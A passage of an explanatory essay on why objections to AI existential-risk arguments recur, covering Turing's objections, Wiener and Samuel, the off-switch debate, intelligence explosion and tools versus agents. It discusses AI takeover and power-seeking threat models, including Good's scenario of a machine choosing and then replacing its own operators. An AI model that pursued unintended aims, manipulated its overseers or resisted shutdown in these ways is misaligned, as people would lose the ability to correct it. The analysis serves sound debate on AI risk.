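# Why the same objections to AI risk arguments recur for decades without resolution

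## The argument for AI risk and what it means for an objection to recur

The AI risk argument is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Those who accept it also think the danger deserves serious attention now. The mathematician Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines might one day take control, and people have argued ever since, without settling the question, about whether to believe such warnings. Experts still differ widely on how likely a loss of control is, according to a large 2026 review of the evidence summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

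Someone who follows the news in 2026 encounters objections to AI risk arguments that subscribers to a few small mailing lists were already exchanging around 2000, along with much the same replies. Explaining this repetition first requires a fixed statement of the argument and a way to tell a repeated objection from one that only sounds familiar.

### The five premises

People put the argument in many ways. Most versions fit into five premises:

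- P1. AI far more capable than people is possible and may come within decades.
- P2. Such AI may pursue aims its makers did not intend.
- P3. People may fail to notice, correct or stop this in time.
- P4. The outcome could be an existential catastrophe.
- P5. The matter therefore deserves serious attention now.

P1 usually brings to mind superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, but less capable AI may also be dangerous. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) points out that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats skilled people at most mental work, could be a threat through sheer numbers if millions of copies ran much of the economy and the weapons.

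P2 draws on two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not share human values. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation.

P5 is a different kind of claim from the other four. Someone can accept that there is a real chance of catastrophe and still think other problems should get money and effort first.

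The best-known academic version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022), has six premises about the years up to 2070, which correspond roughly to P1 through P4. The first two, that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents and that there will be strong incentives to do so, match P1. The next two match P2. They are that aligned agents, whose aims match what people intended, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans. The fifth, that this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, matches P3, and the sixth, that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, matches P4. Carlsmith has no counterpart to P5 because he ends with a probability estimate of about 5 percent.

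Carlsmith reaches his estimate by assigning each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplying the probabilities. Someone who gave each of the six premises a 60 percent chance in this way would put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.6 to the sixth power, or just under 5 percent, even though they thought each step was more likely than not given the earlier ones.

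Cappelen and colleagues also multiply probabilities, but they start by asking how humanity might survive. They find four main ways: science hits a barrier, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that leave humans alone, or people reliably detect and disable any systems that would destroy humanity. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each had a 50% chance of working, given that the previous ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be one in sixteen. The three philosophers are open that this framing is not neutral and that they want skeptics to bear the burden of explaining how humanity survives.

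Their scheme also shows that how an objection is classified depends on how the argument is divided into premises. They count a ban as a failure of their first premise, that AI will become extremely powerful. Under the five premises above, a ban is a way for P3 to fail, because people would have stopped the danger in time. Counting repeated objections therefore requires settling on a list of premises first.

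The strength of the wording also matters. Carlsmith and Cappelen and colleagues both write "will" where P1 to P4 have "may" or "could". Showing that disaster is far from certain weakens the "will" version but barely affects the "may" or "could" version. People probably often talk past one another for this reason, with one defending a possibility and the other attacking a prediction.

The five premises do not cover every reason for worry, either. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists others. People could also cause disaster by deliberately misusing AI, which is different from the unintended aims in P2.

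### When an objection counts as the same one

An objection is a stated reason for rejecting one of the premises or the step from P1–P4 to P5. A rebuttal is a reason to think an objection is false or irrelevant. An objection recurs when someone later rejects the same premise for the same reason, whether or not they know it was raised before.

An objection must meet both halves of the test to count as a recurrence. Suppose someone wrote in 1999, "Superintelligence is nothing to worry about now, because it is centuries away," and someone else writes in 2026, "Superintelligence is nothing to worry about now, because biased software is hurting people today." The second objection is not a recurrence of the first, although half the words are identical. The 1999 writer rejects P1, which gives a timescale of decades, while the 2026 writer can accept P1 through P4 and rejects only P5. News of rapid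 progress in AI would therefore weaken the first objection but not the second.

The objection that people can turn a dangerous machine off clearly meets this test. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the statistician I. J. Good replying in 1970 to "some people" who had proposed standing ready to cut such a machine's power supply. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, listed the objection "We can Always just Turn it Off" and called it very common. Both versions reject P3 on the same ground, claiming that people will keep control because they hold the switch.

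It is harder to tell whether an objection has recurred when it contains the word "current". Yampolskiy also lists the complaint that there is no obvious path from current AI to AGI. Current AI meant mostly hand-written rules in the 1970s and means large neural networks now, so speakers fifty years apart can use the same sentence about different machines. The objection has recurred if the reason behind it is that whatever methods people have will fall short of AGI, but not if the reason is a particular flaw in a particular method. No rule separates these cases perfectly, but it helps to ask what evidence would answer each speaker. If the evidence that answers the earlier speaker would not answer the later one, the reason for the objection has changed.

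The definition also leaves out skeptical positions that combine several partial doubts. The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts positions the same way, treating each as a single departure from the standard case that grants everything else, and acknowledges that this may miss more complex positions. For example, someone who gives each of Carlsmith's premises 60 percent has no objection, in the strict sense, to any of them, but can still doubt the conclusion.

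A dispute is resolved when most informed people on both sides accept one answer for reasons they can state. Losing interest in the question does not resolve it, and neither does a parliamentary vote. Even a good rebuttal does not resolve a dispute until it persuades people who held the objection. One premise can be resolved while the others remain open.

### Where people have had the argument

Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog and then headed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compiled an incomplete timeline of early ideas up to 1993, starting well before computers. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and urged people to destroy every one of them, which covers P4 and a drastic form of P5. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", machines ordered to guard humans from harm meddle in every part of life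 and lobotomise anyone who resists, which corresponds to P2. Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people (P1), and in 1959 Good proposed a mechanism, in which a machine capable of designing a better machine would set off an "explosion".

Good supplied the rest of the argument in his 1970 paper. On P3, he argued that a machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. On P5, he argued that the stakes made even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon worth discussing, and he hoped that people would have worked out the safeguards by 1980.

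All five premises were in print by 1970, before anyone had a machine to which they plausibly applied. None of them mentions a particular technology, and a reply to them need not mention one either, which may be part of why the same objections recur from decade to decade. The timeline is better evidence for the age of the argument than for the age of the objections, because Muehlhauser was collecting reasons for concern and an objection appears only where a writer like Good answered it.

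The places where people argue about AI have changed a good deal. In the 1950s and 1960s they were mostly academic journals and collections, such as *Mind*, which published Turing's 1950 paper covering nine objections to thinking machines. In the 1990s much of the discussion moved to the Extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later two of the argument's best-known defenders, worked out many of their ideas there. The smaller SL4 list followed in about 2000, and then blogs and the community site LessWrong. Today the argument also goes on in the press, on podcasts and in legislatures. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic. In September 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*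 (Stan, 2026) reported plans for senators of both parties to hear from researchers. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the reaction to warnings from insiders at the AI company Anthropic that AI could end humanity. Within two weeks the objections were in print as well. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) objected that such warnings draw attention away from harm AI already does, and *'I'm not buying it'* (Raw Story, 2026) reported that Republican lawmakers had dismissed the warnings as a money grab.

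These venues left very different records. Extropians subscribers had agreed to keep the early years private. Muehlhauser posted what he could find of the archive, which he thought began in 1998, but a reader noticed that it went back to 1996. So an objection whose earliest surviving post dates from 1997 could easily be older.

Modern venues have the opposite problem, because they contain plenty of text but little explicit reasoning. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that skeptics have made their case mainly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media, and that it has received hardly any rigorous academic treatment. They had to reconstruct the premises of three popular objections. Koçak and colleagues analysed 1,943 conclusions from podcasts, on all topics, and judged that 76 percent depended on at least one premise the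 speaker never stated. Deciding whether two people reject P2 for the same reason therefore often means guessing what one of them left out.

### The catalogues of objections

Two published catalogues of objections make the work easier. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, lists 35 objections and a catch-all entry in six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. But he replies to most of them in only a few sentences. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) is a much longer survey with many more quotations from named critics.

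Neither is organized by premise. Yampolskiy's technical category includes objections to four different premises: that superintelligence is impossible (P1), that a drive for self-preservation appears only if someone programs it in (P2), that an AI could be switched off (P3), and that superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic (P4). His "biased objections" don't target any particular premise, and the label attributes bias to the person making them.

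Both catalogues come from people who think the objections are mistaken. Yampolskiy compares some skeptics to people who deny climate change, dismisses one group of arguments as too weak to be worth describing, and ends with ideas for reducing skepticism. He acknowledges that as a safety researcher he would benefit if the field flourished, and adds that as a human being he would also benefit from not being exterminated. The 2023 survey sorts objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". The campaign group PauseAI has since turned a summary of the survey into a page of rebuttals, *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*.

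The catalogues are still good evidence that somebody made an objection, since they cite speakers and dates that anyone can check. They are poor evidence of how strong an objection is or whether a reply disposed of it, because the same people chose which version to answer and then judged the answer. They can also make the debate look more repetitive than it is, because a writer who believes that many critics share one error has a reason to group them together. For example, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy put two different objections in a single section, "We Will Be in Control / The Danger is Not AI". One is that people can rely on an off switch, and the other is that human misuse is the real danger.

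Works with other leanings provide a partial check. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, are similarly hostile to the argument's defenders. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the gaps she herself sees in the case. Thorstad (2026), a critic, identifies which of Carlsmith's six premises various objectors deny in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A test for recurrence needs objections sorted in this way. It is safe to treat an objection as real if it appears in the same form in both a hostile catalogue and a critic's own words.

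### Candidate explanations

Why, then, do the same objections come back? Five explanations are worth testing:

- Misunderstanding and newcomers: people keep joining the debate without knowing, or without having understood, what others have already said.
- Undefined terms: people use words such as "intelligence" and "AGI" in different senses, and some of their disagreements would disappear if they settled on one.
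- Real cruxes: the sides disagree about identifiable questions whose answers would change minds, and nobody has the answers yet.
- Differing standards of evidence: the sides disagree about what counts as a good reason, for instance whether reasoning about machines nobody has built can establish much, so the same facts move them differently.
- Interests: people with money, careers or standing at stake repeat whatever suits them.

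More than one explanation may hold, and the mix may differ from premise to premise. Self-interest is an awkward explanation because each side accuses the other of it. Yampolskiy likens AI developers who play down the danger to tobacco companies, while the Republicans in Raw Story's report think there is money to be made by exaggerating it.

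## Objections that machines cannot become that capable, or not soon

Doubts about the first half of P1, that AI could be far more capable than people, are older than electronic computers. Many began as answers to a slightly different question, whether a machine can think, and people later applied them to the argument about risk.

### Turing's nine objections

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" meaningless as it stood. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of guessing right after five minutes.

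Turing then answered nine objections, five of which people still raise. The other four seldom come up now: that God gives souls only to people, that nerves work continuously while computers work in steps, that no set of rules covers everything people do, and that people may be telepathic, which Turing took seriously because he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming.

The argument from consciousness came from the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody can be sure that other people think either, though in practice everyone politely assumes they do. If a machine could discuss its sonnet as well as a good student in an oral exam, he expected most people to give up the objection rather than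 doubt that other people think. Even if Turing's reply fails, the objection doesn't refute P1, which concerns what AI can do, because a machine that felt nothing could still plan better than any human.

People who make arguments from disability accept that machines can do many things but claim that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X included having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He noticed that people rarely supported these claims, and suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and narrow and had very little memory. He compared them to English children who conclude that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

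Lady Lovelace's objection dates from the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing first replied that machines often surprised him, because people can know a set of instructions without having worked out what follows from them. His fuller reply was that people could build a machine that learns, and that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. This is a fair description of how companies train large neural networks today.

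The mathematical objection holds that machines have logical limits that human minds do not. It draws on results such as Gödel's theorem, which shows that any sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing had a related result, that for any digital computer there are yes-or-no questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. He replied to the objection that nobody had proved human minds are free of such limits, that people often answer questions wrongly too, and that a person who outdoes one machine on such a question has not outdone all machines at once.

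The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. Turing thought few people would say this openly but that it affected most of them, especially intellectuals, and he offered consolation instead of a refutation. The objection is odd in the debate about risk because it uses P4, the possibility of a terrible outcome, as a reason to disbelieve P1.

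Ten years later, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation surveyed the negative arguments in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines". He first issued the paper in September 1960, and the magazine *Datamation* carried a version in March 1963, according to a bibliography that Ptak (2011) reproduces. Armer already complained of semantic difficulties, meaning that people who argued over machine intelligence did not agree on what the words meant. Undefined terms are one of the five candidate explanations for why the objections recur, and that explanation is therefore more than sixty years old.

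### "Machines only recombine what people give them"

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that consistently beat him, supported Lovelace's objection in the 1960s. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune*, reported that he insisted a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how to proceed, so man, as the originator, would stay on top. Samuel had said much the same to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Losing to his own program did not trouble him, since it won through memory, accuracy and speed and used no ideas that a person could not have had.

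Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave a current version of this objection in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He associates great scientific creativity with surprising connections between seemingly unrelated fields, and thinks large language models are nowhere close to making them. He suggests that people build their ideas from a few very efficient mental parts and keep improving those parts while they work on a problem, which is why sleeping on a problem helps. Today's AI systems cannot improve their parts in this way. He calls these ideas hypotheses that need testing.

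Lovelace, Samuel and Narayanan reach similar conclusions for different reasons. A machine that learns from examples would answer Lovelace's objection but not Narayanan's, because he is talking about machines that already learn from examples and thinks they learn the wrong way. His objection counts as new under the first section's definition of recurrence, even though its conclusion is old.

One standard reply, from Turing, is that nobody can be certain their own original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted by a teacher, so "only recombining" may describe people as well. The other reply is to show a machine doing something new, which became much easier in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of pairs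 could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In November, AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers and one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

These results refute the claim that AI would never find important new mathematics. They don't necessarily refute Narayanan, who spoke in July, between the two results, and allowed for a few counterexamples "in narrow domains like Erdos problems". But the Riemann hypothesis is hard to call a narrow domain. Mathematicians can judge whether its proof contains the kind of unexpected connection he had in mind by reading it, whereas no one could tell whether a sonnet met Jefferson's test by reading the sonnet.

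### "Current methods will not get there"

Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early machine meant to imitate the brain, learned to recognise letters and numbers by strengthening the connections between artificial neurons. Samuel thought too little was known about the brain's wiring for anyone to build a reasonable copy, and put the chance at about that of every American having a coronary on the same night. He may well have been right, but neural networks became very capable without being copies of the brain, so his objection ruled out only one route to P1.

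A common complaint in 2026 is that today's AI is too unreliable. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The difference matters because an AI agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 percent of its tasks, which a business could safely give it, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

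The reply is that future methods may not share the flaws of today's. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, makes this reply about learning speed. AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn most things, but the group sees no reason why that should stay true and expects the number to fall as the rest of AI improves. This reply works well against the claim that very capable AI is impossible, since P1 doesn't depend on any particular method. It is weaker against the claim that such AI isn't close, because a new method could take a long time to find.

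### "It is too far off to matter"

Burck also quoted John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who in the early 1960s compared AI researchers to pioneers at the edge of a continent who had tested their axes on twigs. The pioneers could in principle cut down any tree, but trees several miles thick would take "discouragingly long".

The best-known recent statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI may transform society as much as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades and see no need to picture the world beyond that. They note that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to prepare for industry but futile to try to predict computers.

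The AI Futures Project replies that people regularly blame earlier generations for leaving problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance until they were expensive to fix. It also complains that it could not get the two men to name a date or a probability. It guesses from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they mean a delay of 50 to 100 years, whereas it expects AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years.

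Much of this disagreement is about P5 rather than P1. An objector who expects superintelligence in forty years accepts P1 and must be rejecting P5. People who say "not soon" often don't say whether they mean decades or centuries, so a reply about dates can miss an objection about priorities.

### When X happens and someone names a new X

In 1950, Turing thought that people who relied on the mathematical objection would mostly accept his game as a basis for discussion, while those who appealed to souls or to dread of thinking machines would probably take no interest in any criterion. Objections today still differ in whether a test could settle them. One job that AI did from start to finish would refute Chollet's claim about jobs, but no result could refute "It isn't really thinking" if the speaker would say so whatever the machine did.

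Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making predictions that could be proved wrong. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. But people can still disagree about what evidence would falsify them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, and they had already discounted an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

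Predictions that AI will never do X have a poor record. Turing's list of things people said machines would never do included learning from experience and using words properly, which are now ordinary features of AI products. In 1964 Burck wrote that no chess program played much better than an advanced novice. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and by then many people had decided that chess was only calculation and that the real test was language. The test later became mathematics, and after the mathematics of 2026 it is becoming something like Narayanan's sudden connection between distant fields.

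The case for calling this evasion also starts with Turing, who observed that explaining how a machine might do something it supposedly cannot do makes little impression, because the listener assumes that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". On that assumption, no achievement can count, since everything a machine does has a mechanical method. Vague targets make evasion easy too. Burck reported that nobody had programmed true creativity into a machine, partly because nobody had adequately defined it. The objection recurred in the strict sense sixty-two years later, when Narayanan called creativity a barrier to humanlike AI and said that nobody has a clear test for it.

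Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case that revising a test after machines pass it can be honest refinement. They compare AI research to climbing towards what looks like the peak and finding that it is a false summit. People took Turing's game as a goal because they assumed that any machine able to win it would be humanlike in other important ways and able to automate many kinds of work. Large language models can arguably win it but have only partly met those expectations. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall much more than the skills of a working lawyer. People chose the wrong tests in these cases, and scientists are supposed to look for better ones.

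Both readings are surely true of some people. The best way to tell them apart is to see whether the speaker's confidence changes. Someone who says, "I thought this needed general intelligence, it didn't, and I now expect machines to do the rest sooner," has learned something. Someone who names a new thing machines cannot do, with the same certainty as before, probably hasn't. In a guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers who adopted their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5 that one product should not change anyone's mind that much. This is sensible advice, but someone who applied it to each release separately would never change their mind.

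Even if people had replaced X honestly every time, the many failed predictions that machines would never do X would still be a reason to distrust the next one. This record supports the first half of P1, that very capable AI is possible, much more than the second half, about timing, because optimists have also made predictions that failed. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover an important new theorem, but the chess prediction came true thirty years late.

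### Limits outside the laboratory

In the strongest objections to P1 today, critics accept that AI will keep improving and, instead of naming an X, argue that something else will hold it back.

One such limit is the time it takes to learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars went through a similar loop of practice and improvement for more than two decades, because each round had to be safe. Much of an organisation's knowledge exists only in the heads of its staff. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies will not and should not allow AI developers to speed up at will.

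The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the twenty years must reflect how inefficiently AI learns, not a law of nature. It adds that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, from which an efficient learner could find out a lot about people. This is a good answer about driving, but it works poorly for medicine. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and if a drug takes five years to show its effects, even a cleverer researcher has to wait that long to see them.

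Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the pace of AI's effects is also limited by diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through society. Factory owners who swapped their steam engines for electric ones, for example, gained little. The benefits came nearly forty years after the first power station, once people had redesigned factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is caution. A tool for predicting sepsis, for instance, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

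The AI Futures Project thinks that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. In its view, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the companies face hardly any delay in adopting their own products.

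Slow diffusion could delay mass unemployment or an economic boom by decades, and the history of electricity is good evidence for that. But P1 is about how capable AI becomes, and a very capable system could exist in one company's data centre long before it was widely used. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. If they are wrong, slow diffusion gives much less protection.

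They also doubt that there is much room to improve on human performance in many fields. Weather is chaotic, so no amount of intelligence would make it possible to forecast it precisely a year ahead, and they suspect that a surprising number of tasks are like this. The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should fall exactly at the level of the best humans. An observer in 1980 might have thought that nobody could forecast better than professional pundits, but teams of skilled amateurs have since done so.

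### Thorstad on self-improvement

Many people who expect AI to far surpass humans rely on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its progress would then keep accelerating until it was as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

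An intelligence explosion would require extremely fast growth. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Most versions of the idea therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite time. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In practice, curves like this tend to flatten out. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026.

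He argues that such an extraordinary claim starts with a low probability and needs very good evidence, and that good ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014 only because companies greatly increased spending and staff, while the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen. *Summary*, a forum post that condenses the paper, also includes his argument that a process can run no faster than its slowest part, so one step that is hard to speed up could stop an intelligence explosion.

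The usual reply is that these figures describe research by people, whose numbers grow slowly. If AI does the research, every improvement also adds to the supply of researchers. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before, but also doubles the effort available. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last. If the first takes a year, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take a little under four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much effort as the one before, each takes 50% longer than the last, and ten take about 113 years.

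An intelligence explosion can still happen if ideas get harder to find, depending on whether the difficulty grows faster than the supply of research effort. The figures for drugs and chips measure only the difficulty. A bottleneck would limit the useful supply of effort, since extra researchers don't help much if they are all waiting for the same experiment.

Some people in the industry expect this question to be settled soon. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, raised the possibility that people may soon build an AI able to develop its own successor. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is well informed but also has an interest in the answer. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but thinks the description could mean two very different things. It could mean a program that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps those that work, which researchers have had for years, or a system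 that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI. He expects the near-term version to improve mainly speed and efficiency, because a machine can easily check those improvements.

If Thorstad is right, the most dramatic route to superintelligence is unlikely. But P1 would also be true if AI pulled well ahead of people over thirty years of ordinary progress, and his arguments count much less against that.

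## Objections that machines will have no harmful goals

P2 is false if AI pursues only the aims its makers intended, however capable it becomes. Critics have four main reasons for expecting this: machines are tools and have no wants; greater intelligence brings better values; a very intelligent machine would understand what people meant; and engineers design AI, so it lacks the drives for survival and dominance that evolution gave to animals. Versions of all four were circulating by 2006, and the first is older than the best-known warning it answers.

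### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned readers of *Science* about machines that do exactly what people tell them. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the rules of a war game do not match what a country wants, a machine that learns from the game may win on points but sacrifice the country. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Since a fast machine may finish before anyone can interfere, he wanted people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

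He had held this view for at least a decade. The newsletter Pessimists Archive quotes a 1949 article, which *The New York Times* turned down, in which he predicted that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask.

Samuel answered him in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He held that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

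Samuel's reply met only part of Wiener's argument. Wiener rejected the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and he pointed out that checkers programs like Samuel's could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He also warned of something close to rebellion. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. He thought the takeover Butler had foretold was coming nearer as machines improved. Samuel's denial that machines have a will answers this warning but not the one about purposes, which doesn't depend on machines having a will. Wiener illustrated the warning about purposes with genies and monkey's paws because they are literal-minded, and a literal-minded servant is dangerous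 because it adds nothing of its own to the instructions it is given.

Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he remarked on subsidiary intentions. A machine told to make as many bottles as possible could derive the intention to use up all the glass in the country. By Samuel's account, this would be the programmer's intention even if it horrified the programmer.

Samuel never changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation almost paranoid and his fears largely unjustified. That was a fair judgment of the computers of 1981, but Wiener had expected the danger to grow as machines became more capable, so two decades of harmless computers were weak evidence against him.

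### "Machines are tools without wants"

Samuel's objection has three steps:

1. Whatever comes out of a machine, people have put into it.
2. So a machine has no will, and any aims it has come from its makers.
3. So it will not pursue aims that its makers did not intend.

Wiener's warning is an objection to step 3. Even if all of a machine's aims come from its makers, they can give it one they turn out not to want. His point about learning is an objection to step 1, but a weaker one, because Samuel could reply that he had supplied the rules for learning.

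Mark Halpern repeats Samuel's argument in an essay for The American Scholar, written after the current boom in neural networks had begun. He argues that computers still do only what people know how to order them to do and never show volition, and that if a military robot kills someone, its programmer or commander is responsible. As reassurance, he adds that robots will do exactly what people have told them to do, though "not necessarily what we want them to do", which is the danger Wiener warned about.

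This objection may not be the same as Samuel's, because the technology has changed a good deal in between. Samuel wrote of rules that a programmer specified and could read. The engineers who make a large neural network specify a learning procedure, the data and what to reward. Training then sets billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one or can easily interpret. If "put in" means step-by-step instructions, step 1 is false of such a system. If it includes everything that training produces, step 1 is true but no longer reassuring, because people can put things in without knowing it.

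Samuel and Halpern nevertheless object on the same ground. Samuel's own checkers program learned, so he already counted the results of learning as something the programmer had put in. The test from the first section was to ask what evidence would answer each speaker. No evidence would answer either of them, because they could trace whatever a machine did back to something people had supplied. Their objection has therefore recurred in the strict sense, and no experiment can settle it, because it is about where a machine's behaviour comes from and who is to blame for it.

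In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised another version of the tool objection when he criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for instance, finds the fastest route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky thought people could get most of the benefits of very capable AI from systems that only advise, even if machines can have aims.

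One reply to Karnofsky is that a plan too complicated for anyone to check is not much safer when an AI displays it than when the AI carries it out. Another is that people want work done and not just described, so developers will turn tools into agents. The second reply has held up well, since the leading companies now sell agents that write and run software for hours on their own. These agents are evidence against Karnofsky's objection but not against Samuel's, so the two count as separate even though both can be summarized as "AI is a tool". AI researchers who agree in surveys that they expect AI to be a tool could mean either one.

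### "Greater intelligence brings better values"

In September 2000, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list argued about the question "Why would AI want to be friendly?" Several of them expected good values to come with intelligence. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligent beings value such things as curiosity and diversity.
2. They value them because they are intelligent.
3. So a superintelligence will value them too, and will have reason to treat people well.

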